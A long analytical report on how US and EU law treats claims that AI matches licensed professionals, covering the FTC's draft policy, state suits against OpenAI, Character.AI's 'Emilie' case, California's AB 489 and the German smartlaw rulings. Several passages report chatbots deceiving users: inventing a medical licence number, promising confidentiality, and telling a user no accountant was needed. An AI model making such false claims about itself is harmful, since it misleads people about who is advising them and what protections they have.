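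Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks that its own staff do and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). No model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level when analysing a data centre. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is worrying for any plan to have models check their own work.

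Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Someone choosing between them by the index alone would have missed the 17-point difference in how useful they were to Epoch.

GDPval's and Epoch's results can both be right, because GDPval tests whether a grader prefers the model's work to one professional's, while Epoch tests whether the work is good enough to use. Research also depends more on judgment about what is worth reporting, which is hard to put into instructions. However, Epoch's result comes from one small organisation grading against its own expectations, and employees don't always meet their employer's standard either. Blind grading of the model's work alongside work that Epoch's staff had handed in would be stronger evidence.

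A company with results like these could advertise that "professionals in 44 occupations rated our model's work as good as or better than an experienced colleague's in 85% of blind comparisons." This claim is more impressive than "PhD-level" and much easier to defend. The company would have to name the model and mention that the tasks were self-contained.

### The FTC's proposed policy statement

According to Sayyed, the FTC argues in its draft policy statement of July 1, 2026 that AI companies have told consumers, openly or by implication, that they design their systems to give the best answers that current technology and resources allow. Under this reading, a company would deceive its customers if it secretly trained a system to pursue another goal. The FTC's main example is a developer that alters factual answers to correct what it sees as historical injustices.

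The FTC's draft policy statement exempts ordinary hallucinations because it treats the marketing as a promise that an assistant will try to answer correctly, and a wrong answer doesn't by itself break that promise. But "PhD-level" is a promise about results. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the exemption doesn't cover misstatements about how often a system hallucinates. It would therefore give little help to a seller accused of exaggerating its product's expertise, because comparing a product with an expert implies something about how often it makes things up.

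The exemption also assumes that hallucinations come from the limits of the technology. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a law firm's critique of the draft, argues that developers partly choose the hallucination rate, because they decide when a model should guess and when it should decline to answer. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions. It has fairly high confidence in its answers to 800 and gets 98% of those right, but it gets only half of the other 200 right. If it answers everything, it gets 884 right and 116 wrong. If it declines the 200, it gets 784 right and 16 wrong.

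A developer who wants the highest benchmark score will usually tune the model to guess when unsure, since most benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer. A good accountant would be more inclined to decline. A company that tunes its model to guess and then sells it as an expert is therefore hiding a design decision from its customers, and the FTC's draft doesn't clearly address this.

To support its account of consumers, the draft cites a Forbes column about Anthropic's research, according to which more than 90% of users don't check the facts they get from AI. Sayyed accepts that the figure may show that people rely on the answers without showing what they expect of the systems. It is more useful as evidence about warnings. If the figure is roughly right, a line asking users to double-check doesn't change what most of them do.

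Most of the opposition to the draft concerns free speech and state law. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments* (2026) asks the FTC to withdraw the draft, arguing that the agency could use the same reasoning to police whether newspapers are accurate enough. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, objects that the draft doesn't explain how the First Amendment would permit such cases. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the idea that removing bias from a system makes it less accurate. The Cato Institute's *Public Comment re* shares the FTC's worries about state laws but asks the agency to use its powers sparingly.

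Several of these critics would not change how expert comparison claims are regulated. Public Knowledge and its partners accept that the FTC has ample authority over AI companies' marketing. ZwillGen recommends that the agency ask what a company claims about its system and whether it has evidence for those claims, the test the FTC has applied since the Pfizer case.

The FTC's draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) isn't binding. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026) calls a policy statement the weakest tool the agency has and finds it odd that the FTC asked for comments on this one, since it hadn't done so for its other recent statements. BCLP adds that the draft's only example from a real case is an ordinary one about a company that exaggerated what its software could do. Comments closed on July 31, and the Federal Register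 still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August.

### The state suits against OpenAI

States have moved faster. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on June 1, 2026. The suit has ten counts, including negligence, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices, and the state is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Eight more states followed in October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. California sued in November.

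Florida's case rests partly on OpenAI's claims of expertise. One section of the complaint describes how OpenAI markets ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable, ending with Altman's phrase "team of Ph.D. level experts". Another section argues that ChatGPT is neither trustworthy nor reliable. Florida also quotes OpenAI's statement that its ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance by a significant margin" on realistic data science tasks. This statement is more clearly factual than Altman's because it reports a benchmark result. But the section on unreliability doesn't discuss data science, so it gives no reason to think the statement was false.

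The complaint's evidence on other subjects is mixed. It cites an international study in which AI assistants misrepresented the news about 45% of the time, but the figure pools several companies' products. It also mentions lawyers whom courts fined for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, which shows that serious errors happen but not how often.

Florida also cites the Oxford-led trial of chatbots and medical scenarios, but describes it inaccurately. The chatbots alone nearly always identified the condition correctly, but people using them did worse than the control group. The complaint instead says that AI misdiagnoses people as often as they misdiagnose themselves. The trial does support Florida's broader point that ChatGPT may not help users as much as they expect. However, it tested GPT-4o, so it can't show that Altman's description of GPT-5 was wrong.

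A better example for Florida is the tax advice that CNBC reported in March 2026. ChatGPT's answer to a user included incorrect advice and the line "You do NOT need a CPA." The claim that ChatGPT could replace a licensed accountant was in the product's own output to a customer. Florida would still need to show that the answer wasn't an isolated one, for instance by asking the current version a few hundred tax questions and having accountants grade the replies.

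The strongest argument about reliability in Florida's complaint may be its allegation that OpenAI's advertisements, including posts encouraging people to use ChatGPT for their health, don't disclose that it can be wrong. OpenAI can answer that the app carries a warning. But somebody who subscribes because of an advertisement sees that warning only afterwards, and under ordinary deception law a later disclosure doesn't necessarily cure a misleading first impression.

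Most of Florida's complaint is about other harms, particularly suicides, shootings and children's dependence on the chatbot. The state could therefore still win the case if the court rejects its argument about PhD-level experts.

The later suits, as reported, focus on safety. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the eight states accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that it tests ChatGPT's safety adequately. They also allege that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and harms teenagers. The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* accuses the company of deceiving people "about the Safety of ChatGPT". KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety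 claims. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reported that OpenAI responded to the October suits by pointing to its protections for children and saying it wanted industry-wide policies.

Safety claims are more practical for a state to challenge than claims of expertise. If a company says it tested its product thoroughly, a state can demand the test records and compare them with the statement. To disprove "PhD-level", the state would first have to persuade a judge that the phrase has a definite meaning, then produce a fair comparison with experts. Florida's case could lead to a ruling on whether the phrase has a definite meaning, but the parties may settle first, as Meta did in August 2026 when it agreed to pay $18 billion over similar state claims about its social networks.

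## Chatbots that say they hold a licence: Character.AI and the laws on professional titles

A claim to hold a medical licence is easy to check, unlike a claim to "PhD-level" expertise. On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies over a chatbot that claimed to hold a medical licence. The company runs Character.AI, where people chat with characters made by other users. The site has more than 20 million monthly users and more than 18 million characters, including some that present themselves as doctors and therapists.

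### The conversation with "Emilie"

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) rests on one conversation. A state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and, from the many results, chose "Emilie", a character described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

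The chatbot also said that it had studied medicine at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered with Britain's medical regulator. When asked about Pennsylvania, it said it had a licence there too and gave the number PS306189, which is not the licence number of any doctor in the state.

By mid-April, the Character.AI chatbot Emilie had had about 45,500 "user interactions". One user can have many interactions, so this figure doesn't show how many people used Emilie, and nobody has reported how many asked about a licence. Pennsylvania doesn't need either number under its Medical Practice Act, though it might have needed them in a deceptive advertising case to show that the claim mattered to consumers. The Act forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practise medicine, purport to practise it, or "hold forth" as authorised to do so, whether through a title such as "physician"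 or in any other way. The board can ask a court to stop a violation without showing that it injured anyone.

The law firm Cooley (2026) concludes that the bar for proving unauthorised practice appears low, because a company can break the Act without providing any care. The penalty in this case would be limited, since the board is asking for an order to stop rather than for money. Under the Act, such an order lasts until the offender obtains a licence, so it would apply to a chatbot indefinitely. The Shapiro Administration, which announced the suit, said it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continued.

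### Fiction, disclaimers and free speech

Character.AI argues that its users created the characters as fiction. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* quotes a company statement that every chat carries prominent disclaimers that the character isn't a real person and that users shouldn't rely on it for professional advice. According to the law firm Dechert, the company argues that a user who knows a conversation is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it.

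That argument would be more useful against a patient suing for damages than against the medical board, which doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on Emilie. The company can make a better version of it by arguing that an actor who plays a surgeon on television doesn't hold himself out as authorised to operate, and that the investigator had joined the game by making a character of his own. But a frightened patient might ask exactly the same question about a licence, and the software couldn't reliably tell that patient from someone playing a game. It is also hard to see why a story would need a false licence number.

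The company also says that users make the characters, which accounts for only part of what happened. A user apparently wrote "Doctor of psychiatry", but Character.AI's own model produced the licence number during the chat. A commentator in TechTarget expects the company to invoke Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. If it does, the source of the licence number could matter, because it is doubtful that the law protects a company for words its own software writes.

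Other companies' chatbots have made false claims like Emilie's. Reporters from Spotlight PA (2026) tried characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI, and chatbots on all five sites gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when prompted. A model instructed to stay in character as a doctor will tend to supply whatever a doctor would have, including a licence number. Developers could probably fix the worst of this by making the model drop the role whenever someone asks about a real licence, which would still allow most medical fiction.

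The main ruling on the company's free speech defence came in a different case, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy after his death. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims, partly because its users have a right to receive speech, as AEI explains. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She did accept that the company could assert its users' rights, according to Moen (2026) in *ai chatbot lawsuits*. The parties settled, and the case ended in October 2026 without a final answer on the free speech defence. FIRE, a free speech group, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The ruling doesn't bind Pennsylvania's courts and concerned a death rather than a title, so it helps the medical board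 only modestly.

### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, but governments enforcing safety and licensing rules are exempt, so Pennsylvania can probably keep seeking its order. Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general listed the terms they would want any buyer of the business to accept. One was the removal of characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or attorneys, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). That term would reach further than the medical board's suit, which could not cover characters claiming to be attorneys. The attorneys general were still describing the Pennsylvania claims as allegations.

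The sale also shows that people may wrongly infer a duty of confidentiality from a professional title. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America tested the five most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters on the site, and that all five said the conversation was confidential. A licensed psychiatrist has a legal duty to keep a patient's secrets and can lose the licence for breaking it. The characters had no such duty, and by November the company had named a bidder offering $10 million for assets that included its users' chats. A chatbot could mislead its users about confidentiality even if its advice about depression were excellent.

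### Reading California's AB 489

Pennsylvania is applying an old statute to chatbots, whereas California's legislators wrote a new one for the purpose. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which the governor signed on October 11, 2025, has two main prohibitions, which differ subtly.

AB 489's first prohibition builds on California's existing title laws, which forbid unlicensed people to use certain words, letters and phrases to suggest that they hold a healthcare licence. It makes these bans enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses the reserved terms in its "advertising or functionality". The second prohibition covers any term that implies that the care, advice, reports or assessments come from "a natural person" with the appropriate licence.

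In AB 489's phrase "advertising or functionality", "functionality" matters more because it extends the law to what the chatbot tells users. In an advertising case, a regulator would first have to argue that Emilie's reply was the company's own marketing, but AB 489 makes that argument unnecessary. The law also applies to developers as well as deployers, so a company that licenses its model to an app could be liable along with the app's owner. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, so a chatbot that introduces itself as "Dr. Lee" in 10,000 conversations could result in 10,000 violations.

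California's existing medical title law reserves "doctor", "physician", "Dr.", "M.D." and other terms that imply a medical licence. The table shows how both parts of AB 489 apply to three phrases.

| Phrase | Reserved terms | Implied licensed human |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a doctor", from a chatbot discussing a user's symptoms | Very probably forbidden | Very probably forbidden |
| "AI doctor", in an advertisement | Probably forbidden | Probably allowed, unless the rest of the advertisement suggests a human |
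| "Doctor-level accuracy", in an advertisement | Disputed | Probably allowed |

"AI doctor" is a hard case. Readers can tell from "AI" that no human is involved, which should normally be enough to comply with the second prohibition, but the first isn't limited to claims about humans. A seller could argue that nobody thinks software can hold a licence, so "AI doctor" can't imply one. A medical board could reply that "doctor" is a reserved word and that a patient may take the phrase to mean that the software is officially approved to do a doctor's job. The board's argument seems stronger, particularly if the advertisement is for diagnosis or treatment.

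Law firms disagree about phrases such as "doctor-level accuracy". Some have warned clients that they are risky when no licensed clinician is involved, while others treat them as ordinary claims about performance. The second view fits the text better, because the first prohibition enforces bans on using words "to indicate or imply possession of a license", and "doctor-level" only compares the product with people who have one. The answer could change if the phrase appeared in an advertisement beside a photograph of a woman in a white coat and the words "ask her anything", because the company might then be implying that she wrote the answers.

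A seller who avoids AB 489 by claiming "doctor-level accuracy" still needs evidence for the claim. The phrase could also draw scrutiny from the Food and Drug Administration, the federal agency that regulates medical devices. Software intended to diagnose a disease generally counts as a device, and Cooley notes that the agency can infer a product's intended use from its advertising and design, even if the company disclaims that use.

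AB 489 applies only to the healthcare professions. It would not cover DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" or a chatbot that claimed to be an accountant, although other California laws restrict those titles. It also does not cover a product that gives dangerous medical advice without using words that imply a licence.

### Other states' title laws and therapy bans

Some states have reserved titles, while others have gone further and restricted the service itself. These are some of the main laws.

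| State | Law and year | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | AB 406, 2025 | Companies may not offer AI designed to provide professional mental health care, or suggest that it can provide such care |
| Illinois | HB 1806, 2025 | Nobody may offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it |
| Oregon | HB 2748, 2025 | AI may not use nursing titles |
| Delaware | HB 191, 2026 | AI may not use healthcare titles, obtain a healthcare licence or practise medicine |
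| Tennessee | SB 1580, 2026 | Companies may not advertise that AI is a qualified mental health professional or can act as one |

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as having bans by November 2026. The bans are quite different. In Illinois, a company can't avoid the law by calling its AI therapist a "feelings coach" if it still provides therapy. Tennessee's law is mainly about what the company says, so careful rewording would do more to satisfy it.

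Nevada and Tennessee have also extended the idea of a title law from claims about professional status to claims about ability. In most fields, a company could try to prove a claim about ability with a trial of its product. In Tennessee, an advertisement saying "our chatbot can do a therapist's job" would probably be illegal even if such a trial succeeded.

New York's Senate passed a broader bill, S7263A, on May 26, 2026, and sent it to the Assembly. An earlier version let injured users sue, but the amended bill leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Dechert reports that violations would cost up to $15,000 a day and that a company couldn't escape liability by telling users they were talking to a chatbot. Character.AI's disclaimers would therefore be of little use to it in New York if the bill became law.

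Some of these laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to look for ways to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order doesn't cancel any state law by itself. Pennsylvania's suit may be safer than most because it rests on the Medical Practice Act, which regulates doctors and impostors in general and doesn't mention AI.

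### Private suits against OpenAI

ChatGPT doesn't normally claim to hold a licence, so people suing OpenAI have to rely on what it does. In March 2026 the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT practised law without a licence when it helped a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. Other plaintiffs have since accused the company of practising medicine without a licence. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports on a related suit, in which a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical guidance, often mixed with spiritual counsel, and that he delayed care until he had a massive blockage of the arteries in his lungs.

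Private plaintiffs have a harder case to make than Pennsylvania's medical board, because they must usually show that the advice harmed them and many licensing laws don't let individuals sue. They can still use a licensing law indirectly, for instance by arguing that breaking it was an unfair business practice or evidence of negligence. The pastor would have to show that he would have gone to hospital sooner without ChatGPT, and OpenAI would point to its terms of use. In the state consumer protection suits against OpenAI, the plaintiffs must prove deception but not individual harm.

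These suits also raise the question of when giving information becomes practising a profession. A website that lists the symptoms of a blood clot isn't practising medicine, and neither is a chatbot that repeats the list. A chatbot that asks where the pain is and, based on the answers, tells the user to stay at home comes much closer to doing a doctor's work. Courts may be reluctant to count all personalised advice as practice, because a large share of ordinary ChatGPT use would then be unlicensed practice.

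### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah has taken nearly the opposite approach. A state AI law lets companies sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement", in which the state relaxes particular rules if the company meets certain conditions. Cooley describes one with ElizaChat, a mental health app. In January 2026 Utah announced a more ambitious one with Doctronic, whose AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. It can't start new prescriptions, or renew those for opioids, other controlled drugs or injections.

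Utah reduces human checking in stages. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software may issue them by itself, and check later ones less closely. The software is supposed to pass uncertain cases to a human doctor. Doctronic also obtained malpractice insurance that covers the AI, so patients get at least one of the protections that usually come with a licensed professional.

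Doctronic told regulators that its treatment plans matched those of physicians 99.2% of the time. The figure comes from *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (2025), in which the company's own researchers compared the AI with doctors on 500 consecutive online urgent-care visits. A language model judged whether the two assessments agreed, without knowing which was the doctor's, and human experts reviewed cases in which they didn't. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81% of the visits. Treatment plans can match more often than diagnoses because many minor illnesses are treated with the same rest and fluids.

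An agreement rate of 99.2% means four disagreements in 500 visits, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 2% on similar patients. The bigger problem is that these were urgent-care visits, not prescription renewals. An urgent-care doctor works out what is wrong with a new patient, while somebody renewing a blood pressure prescription has to notice that the patient is now pregnant, has started a drug that interacts with it or hasn't had a blood test for three years. The figure would also be less reliable if the doctors saw the AI's assessment before writing their own plans, because that would make agreement more likely.

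Agreement with physicians is a poor measure for renewals. If physicians would approve 97 of every 100 requests, software that approved everything would agree with them 97% of the time but miss every patient who needed a different answer. Doctronic should report how often its AI catches the requests that physicians refuse. At that approval rate, the 250 supervised renewals might include only seven or eight such requests, too few to measure this well. Even if physicians found no mistakes in the 250 renewals, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three.

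Utah's pilot can produce better evidence than the paper because it involves real renewals that physicians check. The pilot would be more informative if the state added difficult test requests, just as Pieces Technologies could plant errors in its summaries, and published how many the software caught.

The company has advertised its service as an "AI doctor". Utah allows its software to do a small part of a doctor's job, but using the term "AI doctor" in California could break the law even if the software made no mistakes.

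### Forbidding a word however good the product is

Title law and advertising law differ mainly in whether evidence that a chatbot performs well is a defence. A company that says its chatbot diagnoses as well as a doctor can defend itself under the FTC's rules with a good enough study. A study is no defence under a title law if the company calls its chatbot a doctor, because the only test is whether the speaker holds a licence.

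California already applies this rule strictly to people. Three nurse practitioners with doctorates in nursing challenged the state's ban on their using "Dr." with patients, and a federal district judge upheld the ban in 2025. The judge thought that patients would take the title to mean a physician, even though the nurses had earned it academically. A high score on a medical benchmark is therefore unlikely to entitle a chatbot to use it.

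A good argument for such a rule is that it is cheap to enforce. Pennsylvania needed one investigator, a free account and a search of its own register, while a fair test of whether Emilie could diagnose depression as well as a psychiatrist would take months and a lot of money.

A title also implies confidentiality and a licence that its holder can lose, which no accuracy test can measure. Athni (2026) describes a debate among scholars about whether systems without accountability or a fiduciary duty, the obligation to put a patient's interests first, should fill a medical professional's role. A title law is narrower and stops a system without those duties from claiming the standing that comes with them.

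The free speech objection is weakest when a law bans false claims to hold a licence, and it gets stronger as the law restricts more than that. American governments can generally forbid misleading commercial speech, but they have less freedom to restrict a word just because the law reserves it for licence holders. Oregon's engineering board fined Mats Järlström $500 after he criticised the timing of traffic lights and described himself as an engineer. He had an engineering degree but no state licence. A federal court ruled in his favour in 2018, because many people truthfully call themselves engineers without meaning that they are licensed. The case shows that a state can't simply reserve a title for licence holders, though "doctor" suggests a licence more strongly than "engineer" does, at least to someone describing symptoms.

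Role-play is harder to regulate, because a ban that covered every fictional physician would prohibit hospital dramas along with Emilie, and a user who wants to write a story about a surgeon isn't being deceived. A law that applied only when a chatbot offers to assess the actual user, or claims to be licensed when asked directly, would prevent most of the harm and restrict much less speech. AB 489 has no exception for fiction, so the boards and courts will have to create one.

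The other objection is that these laws could reduce access to care. That depends on whether a state restricts a title or bans a service. People can keep using an app that has to stop calling itself a therapist, but a ban on AI therapy may take away the only help available to those who can't afford or find a human therapist.

Some of that help may work. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers built, 106 people with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders used it, while 104 others waited. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average, a much larger improvement than in the waiting group. The trial supports a claim that Therabot helps more than waiting, but not that it is as good as a therapist, because the trial didn't compare it with therapists and researchers monitored its messages for safety.

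For somebody on a waiting list, though, "better than waiting" is the comparison that matters. A company in Tennessee could still truthfully report such a result, as long as it didn't present the chatbot as a mental health professional. In Illinois, however good the trial was, the company couldn't offer the chatbot as therapy unless a licensed professional conducted the treatment. That is a heavy restriction for preventing confusion about a title, so Illinois would have to justify it by the danger of the treatment itself, a separate argument that needs its own evidence.

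## European law: lawyer-quality documents in Germany and DeepSeek in Italy

In the European Union, national laws determine who may use the title of lawyer or doctor. A company that only compares its software to a lawyer or doctor is mainly subject to the EU's general rules on misleading advertising, which cover chatbots like any other product.

### What counts as misleading

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers how businesses treat consumers. Each member state has written it into national law, which national courts and authorities enforce. Under Article 6, an advertisement is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even though every statement in it is correct. The deception must concern a matter such as the results a buyer can expect, tests carried out on the product or the seller's qualifications.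 It must also be likely to lead the consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

This is close to the FTC's test, and the tax chatbot's headline would probably fail both. The main difference is that the directive protects an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, whereas the FTC can act even if a claim misleads only a significant minority of reasonable people. If one reader in five took "PhD-level" literally, the FTC might have a case where a European authority would not. The directive also allows puffery, which it describes as exaggerated statements or statements "not meant to be taken literally".

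Under Article 7, a seller misleads consumers by omitting information they need for an informed decision or presenting it unclearly. The directive can therefore apply to a company that never boasts about its product.

An annex lists practices that are always unfair, whatever their effect on consumers, including falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved a product. Many health apps carry a CE mark, by which the manufacturer declares that a product meets EU requirements. An app with only this mark could not advertise itself as "approved by the health ministry".

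The directive applies before, during and after a sale, so an authority could plausibly use it against what a chatbot tells its users. One German court has already treated a chatbot's words as its owner's, although in a dispute about reputation. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false statement about how a campaign group was funded.

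### Whether "better than a lawyer" identifies a competitor

The Comparative Advertising Directive of 2006 lets a company compare itself with a competitor if the comparison is not misleading and the products meet the same needs. The comparison must also be objective and cover features that are material, relevant, verifiable and representative.

In a 2006 case between two Belgian supermarket chains, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the requirement that features be verifiable. It held that an advertisement that omits the details of a comparison must tell readers where and how they can check those details. An AI company that advertised "better than a lawyer" might therefore have to publish its test questions and explain the grading. By contrast, the FTC's reasonable basis rule requires a company to have evidence but not to show it to customers.

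However, these conditions apply only if the advertisement identifies a competitor, explicitly or by implication. In a 2007 case about a Belgian brewer that had compared its beer with champagne, the Court of Justice held that naming a type of product can be enough, even if several competitors fit the description, as long as readers can tell which companies the advertisement refers to. That is plausible for champagne, which comes from a limited group of producers in one region. Germany has about 165,000 lawyers, and few readers of "better than a lawyer" would think of any in particular. German courts have also been fairly tolerant of general comparisons. In 2002 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, allowed a builder of timber houses to advertise that "the Stone Age is over", although the slogan was plainly aimed at brick and stone houses.

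A national campaign with the slogan "better than a lawyer" therefore probably doesn't identify a competitor, but the same slogan on a poster in a town with two law firms might. The seller could also argue that lawyers aren't its competitors because its customers would never have hired one, but that would be hard to maintain when its advertisement tells customers they no longer need a lawyer. If the slogan isn't comparative advertising in the legal sense, the seller doesn't have to make it verifiable but still may not mislead anyone.

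### Medical devices and the AI Act

Health software faces stricter rules under Article 7 of the Medical Devices Regulation, which forbids advertising that may mislead users or patients about a device's purpose, safety or performance. Sellers may not claim abilities that a device lacks, create a false impression about diagnosis or treatment, or fail to mention a likely risk. They also may not suggest uses beyond the purpose the device was assessed for. A company whose software was assessed for sorting patients by urgency would break this last rule by advertising that it "diagnoses like a GP", even if it did so well.

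Under the regulation, promotional material also helps determine what a product is for, so a company can turn a chatbot into a medical device by advertising it as one. Babylon's chatbot was in the lowest-risk class of device. New software that informs diagnosis or treatment now generally falls into a higher class in the EU, and an outside body must assess it before sale.

The AI Act of 2024 comes closest to requiring sellers to publish error rates. Providers of high-risk systems must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and by what measure. They must also describe known circumstances that could make it less accurate. That information would have helped the hospitals that bought software from Pieces Technologies. But providers have considerable freedom to choose the measure, and the figures go to whoever deploys the system rather than into the advertising.

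Most products in this field also fall outside the high-risk category. That category includes medical software that needs an outside assessment and AI that helps judges research the law, but not AI that gives the public legal advice. The supplier of a system that helps a judge with tenancy law would generally have to declare the system's accuracy, but a company selling a robot lawyer to tenants would not.

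The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to take effect on August 2, 2026, and those for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

A different duty in the Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It resembles the part of California's AB 489 that forbids implying that a licensed human is involved, but it doesn't reserve any titles, so an "AI doctor" openly labeled as software would comply.

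### A contract generator of "lawyer quality"

The most relevant European case, which began before modern chatbots, concerned smartlaw, an online service from the publisher Wolters Kluwer that generated contracts and other legal documents for businesses and consumers. According to the Federal Court of Justice's judgment, printed in the German lawyers' journal BRAK-Mitteilungen (2021), customers answered questions, mostly by choosing from given options. The software then assembled clauses that the publisher had developed with lawyers. A contract for a graphic designer took almost 40 steps and had nine sections.

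Luther's *Higher Regional Court of Cologne holds operation of “Smartlaw” contract generator* (2020), a law firm's account of the case, translates the advertising slogans as "Lawyer-quality legal documents", "less costly than a lawyer" and "Our partners: top lawyers and leading law firms". The publisher also called the product a digital legal department for companies. But according to Härting's *Contract generator subject to approval*, the publisher stated on its website that the documents were publishing products rather than legal advice, and it rejected any liability in its terms and conditions. The slogans would have led customers to expect something close to a lawyer's work, although the terms offered little more than a book of templates would.

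The Hamburg bar association sued over the product and the slogans. It argued that generating the contracts was a legal service, which German law allows only with permission. It also argued that the slogans misled customers by implying that the service was lawful and that its documents were as good as a lawyer's. The publisher replied that smartlaw was like the programs people use for their tax returns, and that its customers would otherwise have filled in templates themselves.

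The service and the slogans then took different routes through the courts.

| Court | The contract generator | The slogans |
|---|---|---|
| Cologne Regional Court, October 2019 | Banned as an unlicensed legal service | Banned as misleading |
| Cologne Higher Regional Court, June 2020 | Lawful | Ban became final after the publisher withdrew this part of its appeal |
| Federal Court of Justice, September 2021 | Lawful, for partly different reasons | Not before the court |

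After the first ruling, Artificial Lawyer's *Contract Platform Shock Ban* (2019) suggested that Germany might have to reform its law on legal services. The higher courts instead interpreted the existing law to allow smartlaw.

### Why the product was lawful

Under German law, a legal service is an activity in another person's concrete affairs that requires a legal examination of the individual case. The Higher Regional Court read this definition narrowly. It held that a program working through fixed yes-or-no decisions did not examine anything, and that the customer was the one drafting the contract.

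The Federal Court of Justice rejected much of this reasoning but reached the same result. It saw no reason to read the definition narrowly, and it held that generating the document was the publisher's own activity, because a company that provides a service through software is still providing it. But the court found that the publisher was not acting in a concrete case, because the publisher had written standard clauses for typical situations in advance. Even if the customer answered many questions, that did not tailor the contract to the customer's individual circumstances.

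This reasoning may not cover a modern chatbot. *The German Legal Services Act and the Smartlaw Case* notes that the judgment dealt specifically with a pre-programmed generator. Suppose a designer tells a chatbot that a client in Austria has used her logo on products they never discussed, and asks for a contract that settles the matter. The chatbot drafts terms for those facts, which nobody anticipated when building it. The chatbot's owner can't argue that software did the work, because the court has rejected that argument, and would struggle to argue that the case was merely typical.

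The court also confirmed that merely advertising an unlicensed legal service is unlawful. If a company promises that its chatbot "examines your case like a lawyer" and the chatbot doesn't, the advertisement is misleading. Evidence that the chatbot does so would solve that problem, but a company without a licence would probably still be offering a service that it may not provide.

### What became of the slogans

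The publisher withdrew its appeal over the slogans after a hint from the Higher Regional Court, as Luther reports. The Hamburg bar association (RAK Hamburg) celebrated the result in *Unerlaubte Rechtsdienstleistung/wettbewerbsrechtliche Verfahren* (2021), writing that the publisher could no longer advertise its product as equal to a lawyer's. This is correct, but no higher court ruled on whether such a claim is misleading. Other companies are not bound by the ban and can treat it only as the opinion of one regional court.

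The regional court's reasoning also lost some of its support. It had accepted both of the bar's objections, but the first, that the slogans falsely implied a lawful service, failed once the higher courts found the service lawful. That left the objection about quality. The judges who gave the publisher the hint to withdraw also approved the product, so they presumably thought the quality objection was enough, at least for "lawyer-quality". "Less costly than a lawyer" is harder to condemn, since it was almost certainly true of the price and could mislead only by suggesting that customers would get the same thing for less money.

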